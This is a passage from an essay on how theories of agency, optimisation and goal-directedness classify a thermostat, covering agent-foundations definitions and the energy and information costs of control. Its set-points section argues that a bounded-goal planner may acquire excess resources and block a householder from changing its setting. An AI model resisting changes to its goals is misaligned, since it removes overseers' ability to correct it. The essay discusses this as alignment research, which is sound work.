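The opposite worry is that defining agents by self-maintenance would include too many things. *Living systems* observes that nobody says a candle flame consumes the wax because it seeks to preserve its existence. A hurricane is a more impressive example. Water evaporates from a warm sea, and the vapour releases heat as it rises and condenses. The heat makes the air rise faster, and the resulting winds draw in more moist air and speed up the evaporation. This cycle can sustain the storm for a week or more, but the storm dies when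 it moves over land.

The usual reply is that these systems maintain the wrong sort of thing. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) says that candles and tornadoes have a closure of processes, in which each process brings about another, but not necessarily a closure of constraints. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes closure as the transition "from a flame to a cell". A flame uses up the wick and wax it depends on without making more, and a hurricane cools the warm sea it depends on as it passes.

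This reply works for flames but is less clear for storms. The wall of cloud around a hurricane's eye lasts for days, while air passes through it in hours. The wall shapes the flow of air, and the flow maintains the wall, so the wall looks like a constraint that the storm produces. One could answer that closure requires several constraints that maintain each other. Mossio and Bich accept that it is controversial whether such self-organising systems have a simpler form of self-determination, though they think full closure outside biology is highly unlikely.

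The other way to exclude hurricanes is by their behavior. Surrounding winds steer a hurricane over cold water or land, and the storm does nothing to change course. It therefore fails Bickhard's test for recursive self-maintenance and lacks adaptivity.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) compare a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell. All four can behave stably, but their norms have different origins, and a theory that looks only for stable states cannot tell them apart. López-Díaz and Gershenson direct this criticism at Barandiaran and colleagues, among others. That seems unfair, since the 2009 definition explicitly requires the norm to come from the system's own organisation. It is a fairer criticism of persistence and plasticity, the older criteria for goal-directedness.

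### Goals that do not serve survival

People sometimes give up their lives for a goal. A firefighter who enters a collapsing building to rescue a child is acting as an agent if anyone is, but the action does not help maintain the firefighter. The same is true of worker bees, which often die from stinging intruders to the hive, and of the many animals that wear themselves out raising their young.

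Barandiaran and colleagues can appeal to other levels of organisation. An agent may maintain its habits or way of behaving as well as its body, which would explain why someone keeps smoking despite the damage. The firefighter might likewise be maintaining a certain character or a role in a community. But if the firefighter dies, the habits and character end as well. The community survives and could be called the system that maintains itself. In that case, though, the community would be the agent and the firefighter only a part of it, which is a strange conclusion about someone who decided to go in.

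Mossio and Bich's version of the view is more flexible. Closure could be what makes a system capable of having goals, without every goal being about closure. A firefighter must be alive to have the goal of rescuing a child, just as someone must be alive to write a will, but neither the goal nor the will is about staying alive. This claim is plausible but weaker, because it no longer explains why the firefighter's standard of success is the child's safety. A theory of agency ought to explain where such standards come from.

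Nahas makes a similar complaint about what he calls the autonomy theory. He thinks it explains well how a physical system can have purposes but allows it too few of them. He proposes that agents pursue a way of life, which unifies many different activities over the whole life cycle. On this account, a salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies would be a success. Nahas builds on a rival "ecological" account, which he says describes the goals of organisms richly but may not specify clearly enough which systems have goals. His own proposal seems to share some of this difficulty, because a hurricane also goes through typical stages from formation to decay.

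Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) take a more modest position in *Mistakes in action*. They study "survival goals", such as getting food and escaping predators. They grant that self-sacrifice shows that not all goals are of this kind, although it might help a colony survive. They list reproduction among the goals that keep an organism alive, which is odd because it generally does nothing for the parent's survival and can shorten its life.

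Hill and colleagues are mainly interested in how such goals go wrong. The platelets that make blood clot cannot detect an injury. They respond to what Hill and colleagues call a marker, a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, which platelets normally meet only when a blood vessel is damaged. Platelets can form a clot when there is no wound to seal, which may block an artery, or fail to form one when there is. The fireplace misleads a thermostat in the same way, so having a marker that can mislead doesn't distinguish organisms from thermostats. On this view, the difference is that the platelet's mistake is bad for the organism it belongs to.

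Hill and colleagues also discuss birds that build nests. A nest must be finished before the eggs are laid, so the bird cannot use the fate of the chicks to correct its building. Hill and colleagues conclude that the bird needs an internal standard for a good enough nest. This goal concerns the future rather than a present error. It is hard to describe as a response to a threat to the bird's own existence, because an unfinished nest early in the season does the bird no harm.

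López-Díaz and Gershenson treat anticipation as the defining feature of agency. They distinguish four properties that other writers tend to conflate. Autonomy is the regeneration of a system's own constraints, and goal-directedness is the maintenance of conditions in which it can survive. Agency also requires that the system adjusts its interactions with the environment in light of possible futures, and that this ability arises from its own organisation. A cell might therefore maintain itself without being an agent. The fourth property, open-endedness, is the ability to change the norms and the range of possibilities themselves.

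A household thermostat connected to a weather forecast would anticipate a cold night and start heating in the afternoon, but it would still fail this test because it does not regenerate its own parts and the forecast comes from outside. An organism that maintains itself but only reacts to present conditions would also fail. Bacteria are harder to classify. *E. coli* acts on a chemical record of the last few seconds, which is a kind of prediction that conditions will keep getting better or worse. Whether that counts as acting in the light of a possible future, or only as reacting to the recent past, depends on how strictly one defines anticipation.

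## How definitions of optimisation and agency classify the thermostat

Researchers in agent foundations are looking for a mathematical theory of agents, largely because they want to know how strongly advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Several of the field's definitions of optimisation and agency are precise enough to apply to the heated room, but they give different results. Some apply to the whole room, others to the thermostat's behaviour or its internal workings, and one depends on what the thermostat would do if its heater had a different effect.

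### The room as an optimising system

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls something an optimising system if it tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if perturbed on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.414. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

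For the room with the on-off thermostat and the 6 kW heater, the target set contains the configurations in which the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 °C and the equipment works. When it is 5 °C outdoors, the basin includes every starting temperature that the equipment can withstand. The room recovers from an open window or a crowd of guests, but not from a cut wire. The thermostat can keep the room in the target range at any outdoor temperature between about −10 and 20 °C.

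If the outdoor temperature stays at 5 °C, a heater stuck at 3 kW also brings the room to 20 °C from any starting temperature. That room is an optimising system too, and so is a ball in a valley. The research wiki page *Defining optimization* accepts such cases as "boring" optimisation. Flint distinguishes these systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of perturbation they can absorb and how large those perturbations can be, and a thermostat makes the room robust to changes in the weather as well.

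Flint also considers how easily a small change could redirect a system to another target. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the target temperature from 20 to 15 °C. No comparably small change would make a ball roll to a different part of the valley, and someone would have to alter the genes in all of a tree's cells at once to make it grow leaves of another shape.

The definition requires a "physically closed" system, which contains whatever does the optimising as well as the thing it acts on. For the house, that includes the fuel. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 litres of heating oil, enough for about 10,000 kWh of heat. The room loses 3 kW when it is 5 °C outdoors, so the oil lasts about 139 days at that temperature, and then the room cools to its natural equilibrium. If we seal the house and its cold surroundings inside an insulated chamber, the heat from the oil can't escape, so the surroundings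 slowly warm up and the thermostat may eventually have no cold left to counteract.

Flint grants that, strictly speaking, no optimising systems exist, because everything in a sealed chamber eventually runs down. But people say that a regulator keeps a house within a desired range without adding that the house will eventually decay into gas. To repair the definition, Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only whether the system approaches its target up to some time T. Our house counts as an optimising system if T is 100 days, but not if T is 200. If we assume an outside power source, the house qualifies indefinitely, but the definition then overlooks that a tree gathers its own energy and water, while the house needs somebody to fill its oil tank.

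On this account, it may be a mistake to ask whether the thermostat itself is an optimiser. Daniel Filan asked a similar question about the liver of someone who is trying to make money, since the person needs a liver to do so. Flint replied that the person and the economy together are an optimising system, and that the question about the liver need not have an answer. The same would apply to the thermostat, which is a necessary part of a system that approaches 20 °C.

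### Steering without comparing options

In the comments on Flint's essay, Wentworth objected that the definition requires a process that unfolds over time. A program could minimise a function by solving an equation for its lowest point instead of approaching it step by step, and it would seem odd to deny that this is optimisation. Demski (2019) had already argued in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimisation" for two different things.

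A selection process can try any of the available options, find out how good each one is, and output the best it has found. For example, an engineer designing a thermostat might simulate a winter a thousand times with different values of K and K_i and keep the best pair. Trying a bad pair uses only computing time. A control process takes only one path. The thermostat can't supply 3 kW for an hour and then go back and try 5 kW for the same hour. It also doesn't compare the two in advance, because its rule produces a single output from the readings.

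This makes it harder to measure how much a controller achieves. We can compare the engineer's chosen pair with a random one, but to judge the thermostat we need to decide what would have happened without it. When it is 5 °C outdoors, the thermostat keeps the room 15 degrees warmer than it would be with no heater, but at the same temperature as a heater stuck at 3 kW would.

Demski's examples include a bottle cap, which does its job without sensing or moving anything, and a thermostat, which senses and corrects. A plant is like a very complex thermostat with no target written down inside it. A guided missile may use a simple model of where its target is going, though Demski suspects it relies on fixed formulas rather than a search. A chess program is a controller in the game it is playing because it cannot take back a move, but it also contains a selection process, since it chooses each move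 by examining many possible ones.

Some AI safety researchers reserve the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. The chess program is an optimiser by that definition, but the thermostat, the plant and probably the missile are not. Demski does not think this is the one right boundary, and suspects that a system can be agent-like without searching. A controller might also push the world powerfully in an unwanted direction without having a plan that anyone could discover.

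A household thermostat could easily cross the line from control to selection. For example, it could use a computer model of the house to simulate 500 heating schedules each evening, then follow the cheapest one that keeps the bedroom warm. It would be selecting among options, but only within its model. If the model leaves out a draughty window, the best schedule in the simulation may still leave the bedroom cold. We could reasonably analyse this thermostat in terms of selection or control, which illustrates why Demski ends up unsure whether they are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same system.

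### Reversing the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that leads from what it senses to what it does, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that wants to maximise its profit is one, since it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them.

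Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it sets off to the left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse ends up where it meant to go only a quarter of the time. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will set off to the left. This response shows that the mouse is making a decision. To find out what the decision is for, an experimenter can make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means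 to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the idea to a thermostat by imagining that its heater cools the room instead of warming it. To see what would happen, we can connect the proportional controller with a gain of 1 kW/°C to a heat pump that can add or remove up to 6 kW, and then swap the wires. The heat pump now cools the room when the controller calls for heat, and warms it when the controller calls for cooling. Until it reaches its limit, the room obeys

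C dT/dt = −K(T_set − T) − k(T − T_out)

With the dial at 20 °C and 5 °C outdoors, the heat flows balance at 23.75 °C. Negative feedback has become positive feedback, so any deviation from that temperature doubles about every 1.7 hours, even though the controller keeps applying the same rule. A room that starts at 20 °C cools to 15.4 °C after two hours, drops below freezing within seven, and continues towards −25 °C. A room that starts at 25 °C warms to 35 °C.

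The thermostat by itself is therefore not an agent by this definition. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known that heaters would work this way, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. This result depends on when the change happens and whether the designers know about it. If an electrician swaps the wires in one house after the thermostat has left the factory, the designers will not change the design. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about AI systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy does not adapt to a new one.

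The miswired room is still an optimising system by Flint's definition, though with a different target set, because it moves from almost any starting temperature to one of two end points. Ashby's homeostat does better than the thermostat on Kenton and colleagues' test because it recovered from a reversed connection by itself.

Milder changes show that it isn't always clear what counts as a policy. If the heater starts to deliver 20% less heat than commanded, the thermostat with integral action raises its command from 3 to 3.75 kW and still holds the room at 20 °C. The thermostat has adapted if its policy is the command it gives when the room is at 20 °C, but not if its policy is the equation, because K and K_i haven't changed.

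In the comments on *Discovering agents*, the LessWrong post that presented the paper, one commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A member of the research team replied that evolution would have produced another reflex under other conditions. The decision behind the reflex is therefore evolution's, much as a thermostat "inherits its agency from the humans that designed it". They also suggested that there may be "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, suspected that most readers would find it counterintuitive to treat a system and the process that created it as a single agent.

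Those readers would have a point, because a hammer considered together with its designers would also pass the test, since they would have shaped it differently if nails worked differently. So would the rock in the pipe, if a plumber chose it for its size. We learn more about the thermostat from its failure on its own than from its pass with its designers, which mostly reflects the designers. The failure means that nothing inside the device registers whether its corrections help.

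### Scoring goal-directedness

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a version of Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a device, by the rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by the goal that its outputs serve. The observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them by Bayes' rule. If M_d is the probability that the device descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and M_g the probability that the agent descriptions give to it, then

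P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

In the most general version of the definition, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter descriptions are favoured. A falling stone is classified as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it falls along a parabola. A neural network that plays Go well is classified as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights.

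Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the "knife edge" between the two. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Suppose these are the only two descriptions we consider, and both predict the thermostat's behaviour perfectly. If the rule takes 40 bits to write down and the goal takes 42, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 20%. If the goal takes 38 bits, the probability is 80%. A slight change in the language of the descriptions can therefore reverse the classification. Kenton and colleagues object that such a method has little evidence to use when a system makes only a simple choice, and that it considers only what the system actually does, so it could mistake the well-fitting rock for an agent.

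MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They imagine an agent that chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is zero it acts at random, and the larger β is, the more strongly it favours the better action. For a system that makes one choice among n actions, the score is

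max over β of the average of [log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

where π_β is the probability that the imagined agent gives to the action the system really took.

To apply this to the thermostat, suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and each time the heater is either on or off. The utility is +1 if the room moves towards 20 °C and −1 if it moves away. The arithmetic is the same as for the mouse in their own example, which heads for its cheese 80% or 100% of the time:

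| Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Always moves the room towards 20 °C | 0.69 |
| Moves it towards 20 °C 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Switches on and off at random | 0 |
| Stuck on | 0 |
| Always moves the room away from 20 °C | 0.69 |

The last row describes a thermostat with reversed wiring, which gets the same score as a working one because β can be negative, so the measure also gives a positive score to behaviour that reliably makes things worse. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that it could be given a negative score instead. A negative score seems better for the thermostat, since a device wired backwards by mistake should not provide as much evidence as a working one that it is trying to hold 20 °C.

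Scores add up over successive choices, so 100 correct switches would score 69, and scores are comparable only between systems with the same task. The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a corner of a small grid without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal region was one square and 18.9 when it was four, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of aiming for it. When the researchers instead scored the same policies against whatever goal fitted best, the scores were between about 32 and 35, since the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region. Likewise, a thermostat that holds a room within half a degree of 20 °C is better evidence for the goal "19.5 to 20.5 °C" than for "15 to 25 °C".

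The heater that never switches off scores zero for controlling the temperature but gets the full 0.69 for the goal of keeping itself on. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Any system that never acts at random looks perfectly goal-directed if the goal can refer to its own actions, so the observer has to decide which variables a goal may be about.

A single score for agency may be too crude. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, lists eight dimensions of agency, including freedom of choice, influence, speed of adaptation, coherence and self-preservation. It ranks a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, which can choose only the heater's output. But a thermostat might be more coherent than most people, because its goal changes only when somebody turns the dial.

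### Relative to what?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency can only be measured relative to a frame of reference. They use a thermostat to illustrate four conditions for agency, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach the goal. They think each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not settle.

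We could draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or include the boiler and the radiators. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in our causal model. We can interpret even a broken thermostat that always outputs "20" as having the goal of outputting "20", so we need a principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. The thermostat is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires a change in its rule.

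The examples show that people must make these choices before they can give a verdict. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choices arbitrary, which does not follow. They leave open how to choose a good frame, and suggest that one could prefer the frame that predicts or explains best. In physics, an object's speed depends on the frame of reference, but exact rules convert a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues do not yet have a mathematical definition of a frame for agency, or rules for converting between frames. However, once we specify that we are testing the box on the wall with its heater reversed, everyone who runs the experiment will see the room get colder.

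Many of the disagreements disappear once we specify what each definition is about:

| Definition | Verdict on the thermostat | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Flint | Part of an optimising system | Whether the whole room returns to its target |
| Demski | A controller without selection | Whether it can try out options |
| Internal search | Not an optimiser | Whether it searches for options that score well |
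| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its design process | Whether its policy would change if its actions had other effects |
| Orseau and colleagues | On the border | Whether a rule or a goal describes it more simply |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Highly goal-directed towards 20 °C | How well the goal predicts its actions |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | The observer's choices |

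The rows of the table don't contradict each other, and two of them together describe the thermostat better than either does alone. The thermostat scores highly on MacDermott and colleagues' measure because its behaviour fits the goal of 20 °C almost perfectly. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes it because that fit depends on the heater working as the designers expected.

### Set points and maximisers

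If a thermostat has a goal at all, it is an unusually limited one. The goal is fully met at 20 °C, and more heat would move the room away from it. A device built to make the room as warm as possible would run the 6 kW heater all the time, heat the room to 35 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors, and do better still with a bigger heater. Many arguments about the dangers of AI concern systems like this second device. The standard example is an AI that turns everything it can get hold of into paperclips.

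Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should have goals more like those of living things, which need enough food, water and warmth but suffer from too much. A simple way to write this is

U = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the present value of each quantity, sᵢ is its set point and wᵢ is its importance. Because the errors are squared, one large error is worse than several small ones. If two needs matter equally, an error of 4 in one and 0 in the other costs 16, while an error of 2 in each costs only 8. The system therefore cannot make up for thirst by eating twice as much. A system asked for 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop. Pihlakas also expects it to accept new instructions more readily, because its design would assume that its set points can change.

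The usual reply is that a system can have a limited target and still make unlimited efforts to be sure of hitting it. Suppose a planning system has to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C all winter, and each heater has a 1% chance of failing independently. One heater gives a 99% chance of success, two give 99.99%, and three give 99.9999%. No number of heaters gives certainty, so adding another always helps a little, as does a larger fuel reserve or a lock that keeps the householder away from the dial. Byrnes's example of Joe, whose children are safe today but under threat in ten years, works the same way.

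Pihlakas recognises the problem and describes an AI that might use the universe's resources to verify that it is safe. Pihlakas proposes giving safety measures diminishing returns too, but concedes that guarding against future risks can be an unbounded aim. Needs that are bounded on any one day can also be unbounded over time, Pihlakas acknowledges. For example, a person's appetite for novelty returns each morning.

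Diminishing returns alone will not stop a system from adding heaters. The second heater raises the chance of success by 0.99 percentage points and the third by only 0.0099, but a system whose only goal is success will still install the third. It will stop only if its goals also penalise what it uses or changes. If the penalty for each heater equals the value of a 0.1-point gain, the system installs the second but not the third. The system must also be designed to accept a new setting, because a planner whose only goal is to keep the room at 20 °C has a reason to prevent anyone from turning the dial to 15.

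An ordinary thermostat responds to the present temperature, can operate only the heater it has, and never compares a future with one heater to a future with two. Its moderation comes at least as much from these limits as from its set point, so a set point alone would not make an AI that can plan equally moderate.

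## Whether a controlled state differs in kind from a ball at rest in a bowl

An ordinary thermostat does so little that it can be compared to a ball in a bowl. If pushed up the side, the ball rolls back to the bottom from any starting point in the bowl, even in gusts of wind. Its behaviour is therefore plastic and persistent, and it counts as part of an optimising system under Flint's definition. Yet hardly anyone thinks the ball is trying to reach the bottom. Either the thermostat differs from the ball in a way these definitions don't capture, or its goal is no more real than the ball's.

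Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and considers two easy solutions. One is to accept that the ball has a goal. Ernest Nagel rejected this because almost every process that settles into equilibrium would then have a goal, and the concept would no longer separate goal-directed systems from others. Broken machines would also acquire new goals. When it is 5 °C outdoors, a heater stuck at 6 kW brings our room to 35 °C from any starting temperature, but the fault has not given the heater the goal of keeping the room at 35 °C.

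The other response is that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. Bedau objects that there are probably undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and that someone could care very much about a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

Describing the ball as seeking the lowest point proves little. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* mentions Nagel's argument that we can describe even classical mechanics in terms of purposes, by using laws under which some quantity is minimized or maximized. Any real difference between the ball and the thermostat has to lie in how they work.

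### Nagel's independence condition

Besides plasticity and persistence, Nagel required that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent. At any given moment, the value of one must be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. In his example, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and neither rate fixes the other. The marble in the bowl fails this requirement because its position fixes the force that pulls it back. Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, called the requirement reasonable, while Okasha finds it somewhat obscure.

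It is hard to say which variables have to be independent. Bedau tests several answers on pendulums, which come to rest much as the marble does. If any two variables will do, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with air temperature would qualify, because temperature and gravity are independent, but it has no goal. If the condition applies to the forces that bring the system back, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it would qualify, also without having a goal, because it returns under two independent forces. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnet, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the blood.

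Requiring the disturbance to be independent of the response would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude every controller that works, because a good thermostat makes the heat supply depend on the heat loss. Andrew Woodfield raised this objection, and Nagel replied that the two must be independent apart from the connection that the system itself creates. If someone unhooks Watt's governor from the steam engine, its arms can be at any angle whatever the engine's speed. No law of nature links the angle to the speed, so the link must come from how the machine is built. Bedau answers that the marble's return also depends on how the bowl is built, because the marble no longer rolls back if someone slices off the sides.

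Bedau's answer defeats Nagel's condition as Nagel stated it, but the engine and the marble are not quite alike. An engine without its governor still has steam and a valve, and a worker could open the valve by any amount, whatever the engine's speed. But removing the sides of the bowl also removes the force that pushed the marble back. Nagel's example seems to depend on a power supply that is available whether or not the engine needs correcting, which his condition does not mention.

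The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested instead that the connection between disturbance and response must not be too simple and direct. Bedau replies with an absurd machine in which a steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The length of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The machine is still only a pendulum, even though its connections are very indirect.

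These counterexamples rely on the conviction that a pendulum has no goal. Okasha points out that Nagel and Ernst Mayr also assumed they knew which processes have goals, apart from a few hard cases. Okasha doubts that this assumption is safe, because goal-directed processes may not form a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not people find it useful. But we can ask whether the thermostat and the ball work differently without settling whether either has a goal.

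### Where one draws the loop

We can distinguish the thermostat from the ball by its negative feedback only if we can tell where there is feedback, and whether a system contains feedback can depend on how one divides it up. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that both sides in the dispute over the 1943 definition of purpose had accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds.

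Suppose our room has the proportional controller with a gain of 1 kW/°C and a set point of 20 °C. Its heater supplies 20 − T kilowatts when the room is at T °C. Now take out the thermostat and the heater, and open a doorway to a large hall that always stays at 20 °C. If 1 kW flows through the doorway for each degree of difference, the heat entering the room is again 20 − T kilowatts. Both rooms obey

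C dT/dt = (20 − T) − k(T − T_out)

Both rooms settle at 17.5 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors and at 15.8 °C when it is −5 °C, and they recover from an open window at the same speed. As long as both stay below 20 °C, nobody could tell from a record of their temperatures which one has the thermostat.

If we call the hall's temperature a set point and the heat flowing through the doorway a corrective action, the doorway is a proportional controller. It even compares two temperatures, in the sense that the flow depends on their difference. We could also treat the thermostat, heater and walls as a single object with a resting temperature of 17.5 °C, in which case there is no feedback loop.

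Weinberger finds the same pattern in more familiar cases. A hanging pendulum's position affects the force on it, and the force affects its position, so a negative feedback loop keeps it stable. The running bathtub has the same causal structure as the steam engine with its governor. In the bathtub, the difference between inflow and outflow changes the depth of the water, and the depth determines the outflow. In the engine, the difference between the turning forces of the steam and the load changes the speed, and the speed determines the supply of steam.

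Weinberger concludes that negative feedback does not distinguish the governor from simpler stable systems, and that what matters is how the governor matches the steam to the load. But a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open also matches its outflow to its inflow. If someone widens the drain, more water flows out than in, and the level falls until the two are equal again. So neither feedback nor matching separates control from settling, unless we also say how the correction comes about.

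### What it costs to hold a state

Energy looks like a better candidate for a difference in kind. Pushing a 5-gram marble 2 cm up the side of a bowl gives it about a thousandth of a joule, and the marble uses that energy to roll back. Friction turns the energy into heat, and the marble then needs no more energy to stay at the bottom. If an open window cools our room by one degree, the room loses 2 kWh, which the heater has to replace from a separate supply.

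The heater also has to keep working after the window is shut. When it is 5 °C outdoors, the room loses 3 kW, and an electric heater uses 3 kW to replace it. The theoretical minimum is much lower, because a heat pump can move heat in from outdoors instead of producing it. With temperatures in kelvin, an ideal heat pump needs

3,000 W × (1 − 278/293) ≈ 154 W

When it is −5 °C outdoors, the room needs about 430 W of heating. Halving the leak would halve both figures, and a perfectly insulated room would stay at 20 °C without heating. The power needed therefore depends on the leak and on the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors.

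Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017), in *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, proved a general result of this sort for systems small enough to be jostled by random molecular motion. The minimum power equals the rate at which the system would start to lose free energy, the energy available for work, if the control stopped. The room fits the same rule, since it begins to lose its capacity to do work at a rate of 154 W when the heater shuts off.

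Their main example resembles a pair of protein molecules that a cell needs to keep apart but that tend to clump together. Let r be the rate at which a separated pair clumps, ρ the ratio of time apart to time clumped, and ε the energy that separation takes. If we measure energy in units of kT, roughly the energy of a random molecular jolt, the minimum power is

r × ρ/(1 + ρ) × [1 − 1/(ρe^ε)] × (ln ρ + ε)

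Suppose a separated pair clumps about once a second and ε is 2. Left alone, the molecules are apart only 12% of the time. Keeping them apart 90% of the time takes at least 3.7 kT a second, 99% takes at least 6.5, and 99.9% at least 8.9. Greater reliability takes fairly little extra energy because the minimum rises with the logarithm of ρ. But if the molecules clump twice as fast, these minimums double.

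The energy required can be large. Horowitz and colleagues also considered a cell that keeps a small protein inside a cube one micrometre wide, without a membrane or any attraction to hold it there. The cell would need at least about 100 molecules of ATP, its main fuel, per second for each protein. This would release between 1 and 100 times as much heat per protein as a growing microbe gives off, so a cell would have good reason to use a membrane instead. *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) extends the result to several other kinds of control. In each, the minimum energy required depends on how easily one could distinguish the target state from equilibrium.

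The minimum applies only when the system still naturally tends to leave the target. If a controller can change the energies of the states themselves, it can make the target the new equilibrium. This takes a single input of energy, after which the target lasts without any more. For example, a motor could keep a ball halfway up the side of a bowl by constantly nudging it upwards, but a wedge placed under the ball would hold it there with no further work.

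Adaptation in bacteria also takes energy, because the methylation loop that returns *E. coli* to its resting rate of tumbling runs on chemical fuel. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017) describes a trade-off that Lan and colleagues (2012) worked out between the loop's energy use, speed and accuracy. The power required rises in proportion to the speed of adaptation and to the logarithm of its accuracy. If the error would be 100% without power, cutting it to 1% takes twice as much power as cutting it to 10%. When Lan and colleagues left bacteria without nutrients, the cells adapted more and more slowly but just as accurately.

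Sartori, Granger and colleagues (2014), in *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation*, connect this energy use to memory. When the surroundings change, the cell has to erase its old record of them and write a new one in methyl groups. The amount of new information sets a lower limit on the energy required, and *E. coli*'s receptors use close to that minimum.

The need for energy therefore distinguishes the heated room from the ball, but it does not distinguish controlled systems from uncontrolled ones. The running bathtub needs a constant supply of water and the hall behind the doorway needs a constant supply of heat, although nothing controls either of them. A thermostat in a perfectly insulated room would be a working controller, yet it would hold the room at 20 °C using no energy beyond what its own electronics need.

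In microscopic systems, an observer can detect a hidden energy supply by comparing how much the system fluctuates with how far it moves when pushed. A speck of dust in a tiny bowl trembles because molecules keep hitting it. If s is the stiffness of the bowl, the variance of the speck's position is kT/s, and a steady push F moves it by F/s. A shallower bowl therefore increases both the trembling and the response, and the response per unit of force is always the variance divided by kT. Sartori and Tu's *The free energy cost of reducing noise while maintaining a high sensitivity* shows that sensory systems such as *E. coli*'s consume energy to escape this rule, which lets them respond strongly while keeping their fluctuations low. An observer who finds a system breaking the rule can conclude that something is driving it, but not that anything is controlling it.

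### How much a controller has to sense

Unlike the ball, a thermostat takes readings, so the difference might be the use of information. W. Ross Ashby proposed the law of requisite variety, that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces.

Suppose the outdoor temperature is equally likely to be −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 °C, and stays there long enough for the room to settle. Eight equally likely cases amount to three bits of uncertainty. Each kilowatt of heating keeps our room 5 degrees warmer than the air outside, so we can work out the best a controller could do with a given amount of knowledge about the weather:

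| Bits known about the weather | Heater outputs (kW) | Possible room temperatures (°C) | Bits of uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 23, 25, 27 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.8 or 4.4 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 or 4.8 | 19, 21 | 1 |
| 3 | Eight outputs from 2.2 to 5.0 | 20 | 0 |

In every row, the number of outputs multiplied by the number of room temperatures is eight. Ashby's law applies here because a given output always leads to different temperatures in different weather. With four outputs, the room must have at least two possible final temperatures.

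Having enough outputs is not sufficient, since a controller that chose among eight outputs at random would do no good. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit in terms of what the controller knows:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

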